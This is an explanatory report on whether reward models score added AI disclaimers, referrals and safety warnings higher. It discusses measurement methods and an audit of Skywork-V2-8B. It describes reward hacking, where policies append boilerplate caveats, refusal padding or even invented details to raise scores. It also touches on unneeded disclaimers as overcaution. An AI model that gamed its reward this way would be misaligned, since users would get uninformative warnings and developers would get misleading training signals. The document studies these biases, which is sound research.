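# Do Reward Models Score Added Disclaimers and Safety Warnings Higher?

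## What is a reward model, and what counts as an added caveat?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Chatbot developers use this number in training, adjusting the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

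Chatbot answers often include text the user did not request, such as a note that the speaker is an AI, a recommendation to see a doctor, or a warning about safety or ethics. If reward models score answers higher merely for including such text, training will push chatbots to add it whether or not it helps anyone. Testing whether reward models do this requires clear definitions, because "disclaimer" can refer to several kinds of text and "score higher" can mean more than one thing.

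### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes several ways to collect them. Most commonly, a labeller reads two responses side by side and marks a point on a scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale with no tie. Developers then usually keep only which response was preferred, not by how much. Labellers can also rate responses singly from 1 to 5, and the developer then pairs the top-rated one with a lower-rated one. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In mathematics, a program can do the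 labelling by marking a correct answer as better than a wrong one. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare or grade responses, can also replace the human labeller.

A label records only which of two responses the labeller preferred, not why. The preferred response may still be wrong if the other was worse. If a labeller picks an answer because it gets the dosage right, and that answer also ends with "please see your doctor", the label favours the whole answer, including the closing line. Written instructions only partly reduce this ambiguity. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, that labellers fall back on their personal biases when instructions are vague.

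To build the reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small final layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, chose to examine, began in this way as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The developers then fit the scores to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt and $d = r_1 - r_2$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers response 1 is

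$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. For a gap of 2.8, $e^{-2.8}$ is about 0.061, so $P = 1/1.061$, or about 94%. The odds are then roughly 16 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring response.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. A score of 7 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and any effect of a caveat has to be measured as the difference between two responses' scores.

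Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty on each pair, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the response the labeller chose. If the model scored the chosen response 2.8 points higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.06 and the parameters barely change. If it scored that response 2.8 points lower, the penalty is about 2.86 and they change much more. Suppose the two responses in many pairs are identical except for one feature, and labellers pick the version with the feature 60% of the time. The score gap that best fits those labels is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. The labels alone would justify a gap of 2.8 only if labellers picked the version with the feature about 94% of the time.

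Real pairs almost always differ in more than one feature. Caveats tend to occur with other features, such as greater length, a careful tone or a medical topic, and the fitting procedure cannot identify which feature influenced the labeller's choice.

### How a chatbot trains on the scores

The language model being trained is called the policy. Developers have already taught it to hold a conversation by training it on example questions and answers, so it may well write some caveats before any reward model is used.

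In Lambert's outline, the training program draws a prompt, the policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The program then changes the policy's parameters so that the words of better-than-average responses become more probable and the words of worse ones less so. It repeats this over a great many batches of prompts. Meanwhile a frozen copy of the original policy serves as an anchor, and the program subtracts a charge for drifting away from it:

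$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{frozen copy})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. If the penalty is too weak, the policy can produce repeated text or nonsense that scores well.

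No person reads the responses during this training loop. The score stands in for what people want, and a policy can raise it by exploiting a flaw in the reward model without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. Appending a sentence is a natural way to do this because the policy can leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Scoring flaws can also reach users outside the training loop. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use reward models to choose the best of several candidate responses and to filter training data.

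### Five kinds of added text

In this report, "caveat" means any such addition. The term covers five kinds of text, which differ in subject.

| Kind | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclaimer | The speaker's limits | "I am an AI, not a doctor." |
| Referral | Who else to ask | "Please speak to a pharmacist before changing your dose." |
| Safety warning | A danger in the subject matter | "Never mix bleach with ammonia; the fumes are toxic." |
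| Ethical warning | The rights and wrongs of the request | "Reading your partner's messages without asking is a breach of trust." |
| Hedge | Doubt about the answer itself | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Lyon." |

The hedge follows a template that Fein and colleagues put before answers in their experiments. The five kinds of caveat need to be considered separately because the evidence about them differs. An average over all five could be near zero even if one kind received a large bonus and another a penalty, and a result about hedges does not show how reward models score referrals.

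Researchers define disclaimers differently, which makes their numbers easy to misread. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental-health advice that 41 models give, separately counts responses that advise consulting a professional and responses in which the model says it is not qualified. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counts statements such as "I am an AI" as medical disclaimers, but not "consult your physician". By contrast, the grading rules of *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, list a suggestion to see a professional among the acceptable disclaimers.

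Refusals are also easy to confuse with caveats because the two share vocabulary ("As an AI, I can't..."), but a refusal replaces the answer, while a caveat accompanies it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people and counted phrases from fixed lists. Their "caution markers" cover caution and caveat phrases. A separate feature pools refusal phrases with AI disclaimers, so its weight doesn't isolate the effect of adding a disclaimer to an otherwise complete answer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, has separate categories for softeners and for phrases in which the model invokes its role, such as "I am not a doctor". Its softeners mostly weaken the refusal, whereas a hedge, as the term is used here, weakens a factual claim.

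Hedges are close to the qualified language of good scientific writing. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) is about training with rubrics, which are checklists that a grader applies to a response. It treats qualified language and safety disclaimers or deference to experts as separate targets. For a question about which pregnancy complication is least likely to raise the risk of a certain problem after birth, its example rubric rewards wording like "low association" and avoiding any claim of zero risk. For a question about a patient with stroke symptoms, the rubric rewards a line about seeking immediate medical attention, if appropriate. A model could easily do well on the first question and badly on the second.

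Ethical warnings can turn into scolding. Mu and colleagues define judgmental language as text that criticises the user's request or values, such as "That request is reprehensible." An ethical warning can also raise a moral point without judging anyone, as in "the other person may not have agreed to this."

Actual chatbot text can mix or blur the categories in a table. "As an AI I can't diagnose this, so please see a doctor" is both a disclaimer and a referral. One attribute that Wang and colleagues test on political questions is an opening in which the assistant, "as an AI", promises objective analysis free of personal or political bias. This is phrased like an AI disclaimer, but it admits no limit and mostly promotes the assistant. Another of their attributes, for users who want a conspiracy theory affirmed, is a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing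 distress. This referral is conditional, so it doesn't advise every user to seek help.

### Informative and boilerplate caveats

A caveat is informative when its presence or wording depends on the risk or uncertainty of the case, so that the reader learns something from it. It is boilerplate when the chatbot adds it regardless of the case. For example, if a user mentions being on warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks about headache tablets, "Avoid ibuprofen, because together with warfarin it raises the risk of serious bleeding" is informative. "Always consult a doctor" is boilerplate if the chatbot adds it both to that answer and to one about how many bones are in the hand.

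The same warning, such as "see a doctor today", can be informative or uninformative depending on when a chatbot gives it. Suppose a chatbot attaches a warning to 90% of its answers about dangerous drug combinations and to 10% of its answers about harmless ones. A reader who sees the warning should multiply the odds of danger by nine. If the chatbot attaches it to every answer, the odds don't change, and a reader who learns to skip it loses no information.

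Wording can also fail to fit the case. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, annotators ranked responses to requests about self-harm, and some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. The number looks specific, but it doesn't depend on where the user is, so it is no help to someone in another country.

Grading rules differ on whether a boilerplate disclaimer is enough. Under *AILuminate*, a response may give specialised medical, legal or financial advice as long as it says, anywhere in the text, that the advice may be unreliable and that the user should consult a professional, so a fixed footer passes. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle people's information requests, requires a prominent and specific disclaimer for full marks when the response takes the place of professional judgment. It also requires that there be no disclaimer where none is warranted,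 as in an explanation of what a mortgage is. Training a chatbot on the *AILuminate* rule would reward it for adding the footer, whereas the *WildSEEK* rule would require it to recognise when a disclaimer is warranted.

A reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot detect whether the policy adds the same line to all its other responses. But it does have the prompt, so a well-fitted reward model could score "see a doctor today" higher after a description of chest pain and lower after a description of a paper cut, provided it learned to do so from the preference pairs.

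### Three claims in one question

The question of whether reward models score added caveats higher combines three claims that can each be true or false independently.

- Raters prefer a response with a caveat to the same response without one.
- Reward models give the version with the caveat a higher score when the rest of the content stays fixed. Researchers approximate this with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the caveat.
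- Policies in training learn to add caveats because the caveats raise the score.

A reward model could score caveats higher even if raters are indifferent to them. If raters keep choosing thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to end with a referral, the model may learn to reward the referral. The preference may also come from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model starts as a language model and inherits its representations, so some of its preferences may predate its training on rater comparisons.

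A reward model could also score caveats higher without the policy learning to add them. The higher scores may occur only on prompts that are rare in training, or the penalty for drifting from the starting model may outweigh them. Developers can also add a second signal, as Mu and colleagues do when they add a score based on explicit rules to the reward model's score. Conversely, a chatbot may use many caveats not because of a reward model but because the example answers it first trained on contained them, or because the company deploying it asked for them in its instructions. Counting disclaimers in a chatbot's output is therefore weak evidence of how its reward model scored them.

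A developer should want a reward model to score a response higher for a useful caveat, such as the warfarin warning. The higher score is a bias when the added caveat does nothing for the reader.

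## How can the effect of a caveat be separated from the rest of the response?

Comparing the average scores of chatbot responses with and without a caveat shows only a correlation, because the two groups also differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison the naive method. Caveats tend to come with riskier questions, longer answers and a more careful tone. Some chatbots also add caveats far more often than others, so the group with caveats contains more of their answers. Collecting more responses doesn't remove these differences.

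Riskier prompts can bias the naive method. The Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could add three points to the score of every answer about drug doses, but not to answers about geography, and still predict raters' choices equally well. If caveats occur mainly in the drug answers, the naive method would make those three points look like an effect of the caveats.

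Using the same prompts for both groups removes that problem but leaves others. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 questions. The reward model gives every answer from chatbot A a score of 6 and every answer from chatbot B a score of 2, because A's answers are better. Caveats don't affect the score, but A uses them more, so answers with caveats still have a higher average score.

| | Answers with a caveat | Answers without |
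|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A (score 6) | 80 | 20 |
| Chatbot B (score 2) | 20 | 80 |
| Average score | 5.2 | 2.8 |

The naive method finds a gap of 2.4 in favour of caveats, which corresponds to a 92% chance that a rater prefers the response with one, even though deleting every caveat would change no score. If each caveat instead lowered a response's score by one point, the average with caveats would fall to 4.2, and the naive method would still find a gap of 1.4 in their favour.

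Inspecting individual responses is not reliable either. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, had GPT-4o compare a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one and propose features that might explain the gap. They added each feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals moved the score in the expected direction both times. Some failures may reflect poor rewriting, but many plausible explanations were probably wrong.

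*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists a penalty for advice to see a doctor among 52 reward model biases. Anthropic researchers described these biases in synthetic documents to give a language model a hidden objective for auditors to find. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) confirms that they are false beliefs about reward models, so the list is no evidence of how real reward models score referrals.

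### Averaging over matched pairs

Counterfactual pairs avoid these problems. For a prompt $x$, let $y_i^{+}$ be the version of response $i$ with the caveat and $y_i^{-}$ the version without it. The caveat effect is the average difference in score over such pairs:

$$\text{caveat effect} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\, r(x, y_i^{+}) - r(x, y_i^{-}) \,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{x}$ is an average over prompts and $\mathbb{E}_{i}$ is an average over the pairs for each prompt. Wang and colleagues apply this formula to any feature of a response and call the result "bias strength". Each subtraction compares two scores for the same prompt, so differences in baseline score between prompts cancel. Both versions also come from the same answer, so the quality of the chatbot cancels too. In the example above, the difference would be 0 for every pair, or −1 in the variant where a caveat lowers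 the score by one point. Developers can also use counterfactual pairs to retrain a reward model, as in *DynaCF* (2026).

The result depends on the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B scored responses with lists much higher on how-to questions, but not on a broad mixture of prompts. The result also depends on the starting answers. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect on responses that already have a feature from the effect on responses that lack it, and their estimates of the two can differ substantially. For caveats, the first effect is the score a chatbot would lose by dropping the caveats it now writes, and the second is the score it would gain by adding caveats to answers without them. The second is more relevant to whether training pushes chatbots towards more caveats.

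### Appending a sentence or rewriting the answer

The simplest way to make a pair is to append a fixed sentence to an existing answer. The rest of the answer stays identical, and anyone can repeat the test. But the sentence may not fit the answer. "Please consult a doctor" makes no sense after advice on formatting a spreadsheet, and it is redundant after an answer that already ends with a referral. In both cases the score partly reflects the poor fit. Position may matter too, because many reward models compute the score from their internal state at the end of the response, which could give the last sentence extra weight. The result also applies to only one wording, so a researcher needs to test several to learn about referrals in general.

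The alternative is to have a language model write the caveat into the answer. Wang and colleagues tell their rewriting models to make only "minimal, targeted" changes, to keep the length, style and tone about the same, and to leave even mistakes and harmful content unchanged. They checked whether the models followed the instructions. The suggestion to speak to a mental health professional, for example, appeared in about 6% of the original answers and 99.9% of the rewritten ones. A language model also graded how cleanly each pair of answers isolated its feature, and gave the vast majority 9 or 10 out of 10.

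A caveat added by rewriting the response fits the answer better, but the rewrite may change other things too. *VoirDire* (2026), which is about calibrating LLM judges, distinguishes two errors. A rewrite can accidentally alter the content under evaluation, or it can introduce other unintended changes. A rewriter that adds a referral might also soften "take 400 mg" to "a typical dose is 400 mg", or correct the spelling. An instruction to keep the length constant can also lead the rewriter to cut a useful sentence to make room for the caveat. According to *VoirDire*, checks need not remove every such error as long as the errors stay small relative to the intended change. That standard is hard to meet for a one-sentence caveat, whose own effect may be small.

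### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) is a method for correcting these side effects. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o fixed typos even when they told it to change only the attribute being studied. If a researcher compares an original answer with its rewrite, the score difference therefore includes the effect of those fixes. RATE instead compares two rewritten texts. Applied to caveats, it would work as follows.

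1. Take an answer without a caveat and have a language model add one, changing nothing else.
2. Have the same model remove the caveat from the new version, again changing nothing else.
3. Score both rewritten texts and subtract the score of the one without the caveat. The original's score plays no part.
4. For an answer that already has a caveat, have the model remove it and then put it back, and subtract in the same way.
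5. Average the differences over all the answers.

For an answer $y$ that starts without a caveat, the difference is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ is a rewrite of $y$ with the caveat and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ a rewrite without it.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with its first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests a large penalty for starting with a vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives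 the correct answer, 0. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates both fell further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

They then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They concluded that the well-known bonus for longer responses may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. RATE is also inexpensive, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

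The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature, and that they contribute to the score separately from the feature itself. Typo correction meets the first assumption because GPT-4o fixes typos in either direction. Length does not, because adding a caveat makes the answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter. RATE's estimate for a caveat would therefore still include any score change that comes from simply adding a sentence.

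### Controls for length, risk and fit

Extra length can raise or lower a reward model's score. Fein and colleagues took school maths problems and generated a wrong answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer for each. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing between correct and wrong answers of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer reward models favoured shorter answers, and some scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bonus for length and may have overcorrected. Padding an answer to nearly three times its length is a much bigger change than adding a caveat, so these results don't show how much a caveat's length would change the score.

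A test can separate the effect of a caveat's content from the effect of adding a sentence by comparing the caveat with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "The points above cover the main parts of your question." If the caveat raises the score by 0.9 and the neutral sentence raises it by 0.7, the caveat's content accounts for only 0.2. If the caveat lowers the score by 0.1 and the neutral sentence lowers it by 0.4, the caveat's content adds 0.3, even though comparing the response with and without the caveat shows a penalty. Any one neutral sentence may read as filler, so a careful test uses several.

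Researchers also need to sort prompts by real risk, ideally before any scoring and using people who see only the prompt. Suppose caveats lower the score by 0.2 on the 90% of prompts that are harmless and raise it by 1.8 on the 10% that are dangerous. The average effect of caveats is then zero, even though the reward model is doing what a developer would want.

Even on dangerous prompts, a reward model might score a response higher for containing any warning, relevant or not. A researcher can check by swapping warnings between prompts, so that each warning appears once where it fits and once where it doesn't. Suppose a warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin adds 1.2 points after a question about warfarin and 1.1 after a question about hay fever tablets. Almost all of the increase then comes from the presence of a warning, not its relevance. If the misplaced warning lowers the score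 instead, the score depends on whether the warning fits the question.

Fixed sentences work better than rewrites for the mismatched half of this test. Reber and colleagues found that a rewriter produces odd text when a feature doesn't apply to a response. Asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". A rewriter adding a safety warning to a harmless answer would probably have to invent a danger.

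Using several rewriters guards against the quirks of any one of them. Wang and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the score changes from each pair of rewriters correlated across responses. But different models can share habits, such as correcting grammar, so agreement among them doesn't replace rewriting twice. To save money, they used the original answer as the version without the feature, which leaves their estimates open to the problem that RATE corrects. The originals came from six open models, some very small, so polish from the stronger rewriters could have inflated the measured bonuses.

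### When a higher score counts as a bias

A positive caveat effect that survives all these controls may still be deserved, and deciding whether it is requires a standard from outside the reward model. Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a cheaper substitute for human judges. They count a feature as a bias only if the reward model scores responses with it higher on average and the judge prefers the version with the feature in fewer than half of the pairs, counting each tie as half a win. Similarly, He and colleagues keep only features that appear unrelated to the quality of the response.

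Under such a rule, a caveat that raises the score is not flagged as a bias if the judge also prefers it, however large the increase. An audit that lists no caveats therefore can't show that they have no effect on a reward model's scores. The Skywork audit included requests for medical advice among its 20 topics, yet none of the 17 features that reached the final test came from that topic. The reward model may not score referrals higher there, the judge may have approved of them, or the search may never have proposed one.

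The choice of judge matters more for caveats than for most features. Wang and colleagues argue that any capable, well-aligned judge would work, since the biases they found are plainly undesirable to people. That is convincing for triple spaces between words, one of their findings, but less so for advice to see a doctor, which some readers value and others skip. An LLM judge that favours boilerplate would hide the same tendency in the reward model.

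The rule also ignores the size of the bonus. Suppose a judge picks the version with a caveat 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If the reward model adds 3 points for the caveat, it predicts a 95% preference, but the rule still classes the bonus as unbiased because the judge prefers the caveat more than half the time. Converting the judge's or raters' win rate into a score gap and comparing it with the caveat effect would show how much of the bonus is excess.

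## Do reward models score a response higher when a caveat is added?

At least one leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, gives higher scores to answers with certain caveats on certain topics. Wang and colleagues found this in an audit that measured how many reward points each addition changed the score by. Part of the gain probably comes from adding any text at all to a very short answer. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on another developer's reward model, though studies of other reward models and of LLM judges give less direct evidence.

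### How the audit arrived at caveats

Wang and colleagues built an automated search for biases of any kind in Skywork-V2-8B, and the results included several caveats. When they published in February 2026, the model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how reliably reward models pick the better response.

They ran the search separately for each of 20 handwritten topics, including Python debugging, medical advice and requests for help with common unethical behaviour.

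1. One language model thought up situations in which a user might raise the topic, and another wrote several prompts for each situation.
2. Six open chat models answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.
3. A language model read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that set the top answers apart. The researchers had reversed the scores it saw, so the highest-scoring answers looked like the worst ones. This steered the list towards features that people would object to.
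4. GPT-5 mini added each feature to existing answers. The researchers kept the features that raised the score most and that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, liked least.
5. A language model wrote four variations on each surviving feature, and the testing and varying continued for five rounds.

The researchers then tested the remaining features on new prompts with all three rewriting models. They removed duplicates and features that people might not mind, which left 17 features from 7 of the 20 topics. They ran a last test on prompts that no earlier step had used. A result counted only if it held for at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten features passed for both the reward model and the judge.

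The variations can end up very different from the first one. On political questions, the search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40. It moved to repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and then to extra spaces, which raised it by 0.91. It ended with triple spaces between words.

Each feature's wording survived several rounds of selection for a high score. The final test on unused prompts guards against flukes, but an ordinary "consult a professional" line might still raise the score less than the referral the search found.

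### What each addition was worth

Three of the ten confirmed biases are caveats: a referral, an AI disclaimer and one type of ethical warning. The table compares them with other additions from the same audit. Each cell lists results for answers rewritten by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order. The judge's percentages count a tie as half a win.

| Prompts | Addition | Change in score | Judge preferred it |
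|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Encourages the user to gather evidence | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Praises the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.24, +1.05, +0.39 | 22%, 36%, 9% |
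| Political opinions | Opens "As an AI" and promises objective analysis | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 36%, 41%, 40% |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Political opinions | Says what would change the assistant's view | +3.08, +1.99, +1.71 | 43%, 59%, 33% |
| Help with unethical behaviour | Short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the platform or police | +2.07, +1.77, +0.58 | 12%, 33%, 16% |
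| Help with unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |
| Python debugging | Ends "Hope this helps!" | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% |

The referral produced the largest gain of the three caveats, 2.46 to 3.20 points, with a margin of error of about 0.34 points for each rewriter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps of that size mean that Skywork-V2-8B predicts a rater would choose the version with the referral 92% to 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it in about a fifth of the pairs. That low rate is understandable, since a user who asks whether Tupac Shakur faked his death may well feel insulted by a mention of mental health professionals. Human raters might judge it differently, although Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that people who say they value safety give caution phrases more credit.

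The "As an AI" opening raised the reward model's score less than the referral did. Its gains correspond to a predicted preference of 76% to 79%, compared with the judge's 36% to 41%, so the gap between the reward model and the judge was smaller than for the referral.

The reporting checklist is a practical ethical warning that tells a user who asks for help with a misdeed how to report it instead. The gain in score from adding it depended heavily on the rewriter. With Grok 4.1 Fast, the gain was 0.58 with a margin of error of 0.76, so it could be zero. The checklist has three or four steps and is longer than the other two caveats, and the rewriters successfully inserted it in only about 92% of the answers.

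Reward models also scored responses 1.71 to 3.08 points higher when they said what would change the assistant's view. This addition resembles a caveat because it implies that the view is provisional. The judge was split on it, so Wang and colleagues do not count it as a confirmed bias.

### How much of the gain comes from the caveat itself?

Wang and colleagues print three randomly drawn pairs for the mental health referral, and two of the three original answers are bare refusals. One user wanted confirmation that aircraft trails are a cover for population control and got "I can't help with that." The rewritten version adds a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the matter is causing distress, which lengthens the answer from 5 words to 18. Adding a referral to an answer that short unavoidably makes it longer. The third original is a single sentence saying that no credible evidence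 supports the stolen-election claim. For the feature about how wrongdoers get caught, all three printed originals are refusals of one or two sentences.

Three pairs per feature are too few to show how common such refusals were. If they were common, the audit mostly measured what a referral adds to a refusal. A bare refusal doesn't help the user, so almost any relevant sentence could improve it. The same referral might add much less to a full answer.

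On the conspiracy prompts, putting triple spaces between words raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 2.37 points, nearly as much as the smallest gain from the referral. Triple spaces only make an answer harder to read, so a gain of more than two points on these prompts is weak evidence that the model responds to what a referral means.

Yet not every added sentence raised the score as much as the referral did. The line praising the user's vigilance added 1.05 points at most. About a third of the original answers already contained something like it, which lowers the average gain, but correcting for that gives only about 1.6 points, half the referral's gain with the same rewriter. The comparison is imperfect because the line about vigilance flatters a false belief, and the reward model may have scored it lower for that. A neutral sentence might have scored higher.

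On political questions, opening with "As an AI" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score about as much as triple spaces did, so the audit gives no reason to think that the model scores a disclaimer higher than a typing error. The two gains could still have different causes. Not every opening raises the score, since a cheerful affirmative one such as "Sure" lowered it by 0.48 on a broad mixture of prompts.

The reporting checklist has the most awkward comparison of the three. The checklist helps the police, but it scored about the same as a description of the mistakes that get people caught, which could help a wrongdoer avoid detection. With GPT-5 mini as the rewriter, the checklist gained 2.07 points and the list of mistakes 1.87. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 1.77 and 1.57. These differences of 0.2 are well within the margins of error, which run from 0.65 to 0.90. Most likely, the reward model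 scored a refusal higher when it continued with material on the same subject, whether that material helped the police or the wrongdoer.

Invented facts had a similar effect. On questions about events that never happened, Wang and colleagues had rewriters add specific false details that were not obviously wrong. The score rose by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the rewritten answer in only 16% of pairs. The original answers they print for this topic are again one-line statements that the assistant can't verify the claim.

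Short refusals don't explain everything, because "Hope this helps!" added about 0.9 points on Python questions, where users asked for sample code. The judge rated responses with and without the line as equal. If a polite closing line also added 0.9 points on conspiracy prompts, the referral would still add another 1.6 to 2.3 points. This is only a rough guess, since the effect of a feature on Skywork-V2-8B's scores can vary widely between topics. Triple spaces lowered the score by 2.20 on Python questions and by 3.68 on requests to draft a workplace email.

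He and colleagues, using a smaller model from the same Skywork family, give an example of how much the starting answer matters. The user asked why waves are always on land. A poor answer scored −4.16, and its score rose by 2.47 when a rewriter replaced an irrelevant closing question with one asking which type of wave the user meant. A good answer to the same prompt scored 4.63 and already ended by inviting the user to specify the type. Removing that line lowered its score by only 0.31. This is only one prompt, but a caveat could easily work the same way, raising the score a lot at the end of a refusal and very little at the end of a thorough answer.

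Caveats raised the scores of the answers Wang and colleagues tested, so a chatbot that often refuses could score higher by adding them. We don't yet know whether a chatbot that answers in full could gain as much. Splitting the existing pairs by the length of the original answer would be an easy way to find out.

### No result for medical advice

The audit has no figure for advice to see a doctor, probably the caveat most people have in mind, because no feature from the medical-advice topic reached the final test. No features from the topics on moral dilemmas or emotional support, where caveats are also natural, reached it either.

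This null result does not support the idea that reward models favour medical referrals, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the search relies on a language model to propose features. Wang and colleagues tested this step by planting artificial biases in a reward model, for affirmative openings, section headings and bulleted lists, and counting how often the language model proposed the right feature. It did best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the feature. If nearly every sampled answer to a health question told the user to see a doctor, the language model had few answers without a referral to compare them with.

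Because calls to the judge were expensive, the researchers made only one attempt per topic in their main comparison of search settings and audited only the Skywork-V2 family. They think the search is unlikely to have missed any obvious bias that runs across many topics. It could still have missed a bonus for "see your doctor" that is large on health questions and absent elsewhere.

A direct test would need no search, only answers to a few hundred health questions and a neutral sentence as the control.

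### What is known about other reward models

He et al. come closest to studying this question in another developer's model, RM-Mistral-7B. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, collected its explanations for 100 pairs of responses, and had other models group them into 15 tendencies. One of the 15 is a preference for responses that identify safety, health, legal, ethical or interpersonal risks and redirect the user to safer guidance.

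This tendency combines a warning with better advice, and He and colleagues don't report how large it is. Individual explanations are also unreliable. For RM-Mistral-7B, only 43% to 45% of them passed both the adding and the removing test. The same list of tendencies includes a preference for direct answers with little unnecessary commentary, so a generic caveat could lower a response's score even though one that fits the question could raise it.

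Other researchers have looked inside reward models instead of changing the responses. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a short list of active features, drawn from many thousands, which people can often describe in words. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a network into a reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of the features:

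$$r = \sum_i z_i \, w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active at the end of the response, and $w_i$ is a fixed weight learned from preference pairs, so anyone can see whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

One feature, which GPT-4o labelled "ethical considerations", has a weight of +0.000706. The positive sign is consistent with the idea that ethical language increases reward. For comparison, a feature for calculations and programming has a slightly larger weight of +0.000801, and a feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.000877. The effect on the score also depends on the feature's activation. An activation of 1,000 would add about 0.7 points, and an activation of 100 would add only 0.07.

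The feature's label is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues list three sentences that activate it. One is a safety warning against asking for sensitive information by email. Another proposes talking about equality and respect instead, which sounds like the end of a refusal. The third is a stock closing line that invites further questions and has no ethical content. The feature may track the polite, responsible tone of chatbot text more than ethics. If so, the rewards for an ethical sentence and a pleasant sign-off would partly be the same, and it would be less surprising that adding "Hope this helps!" raises Skywork-V2-8B's score. This link is speculative because the two reward models differ, although Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on an earlier Skywork preference dataset.

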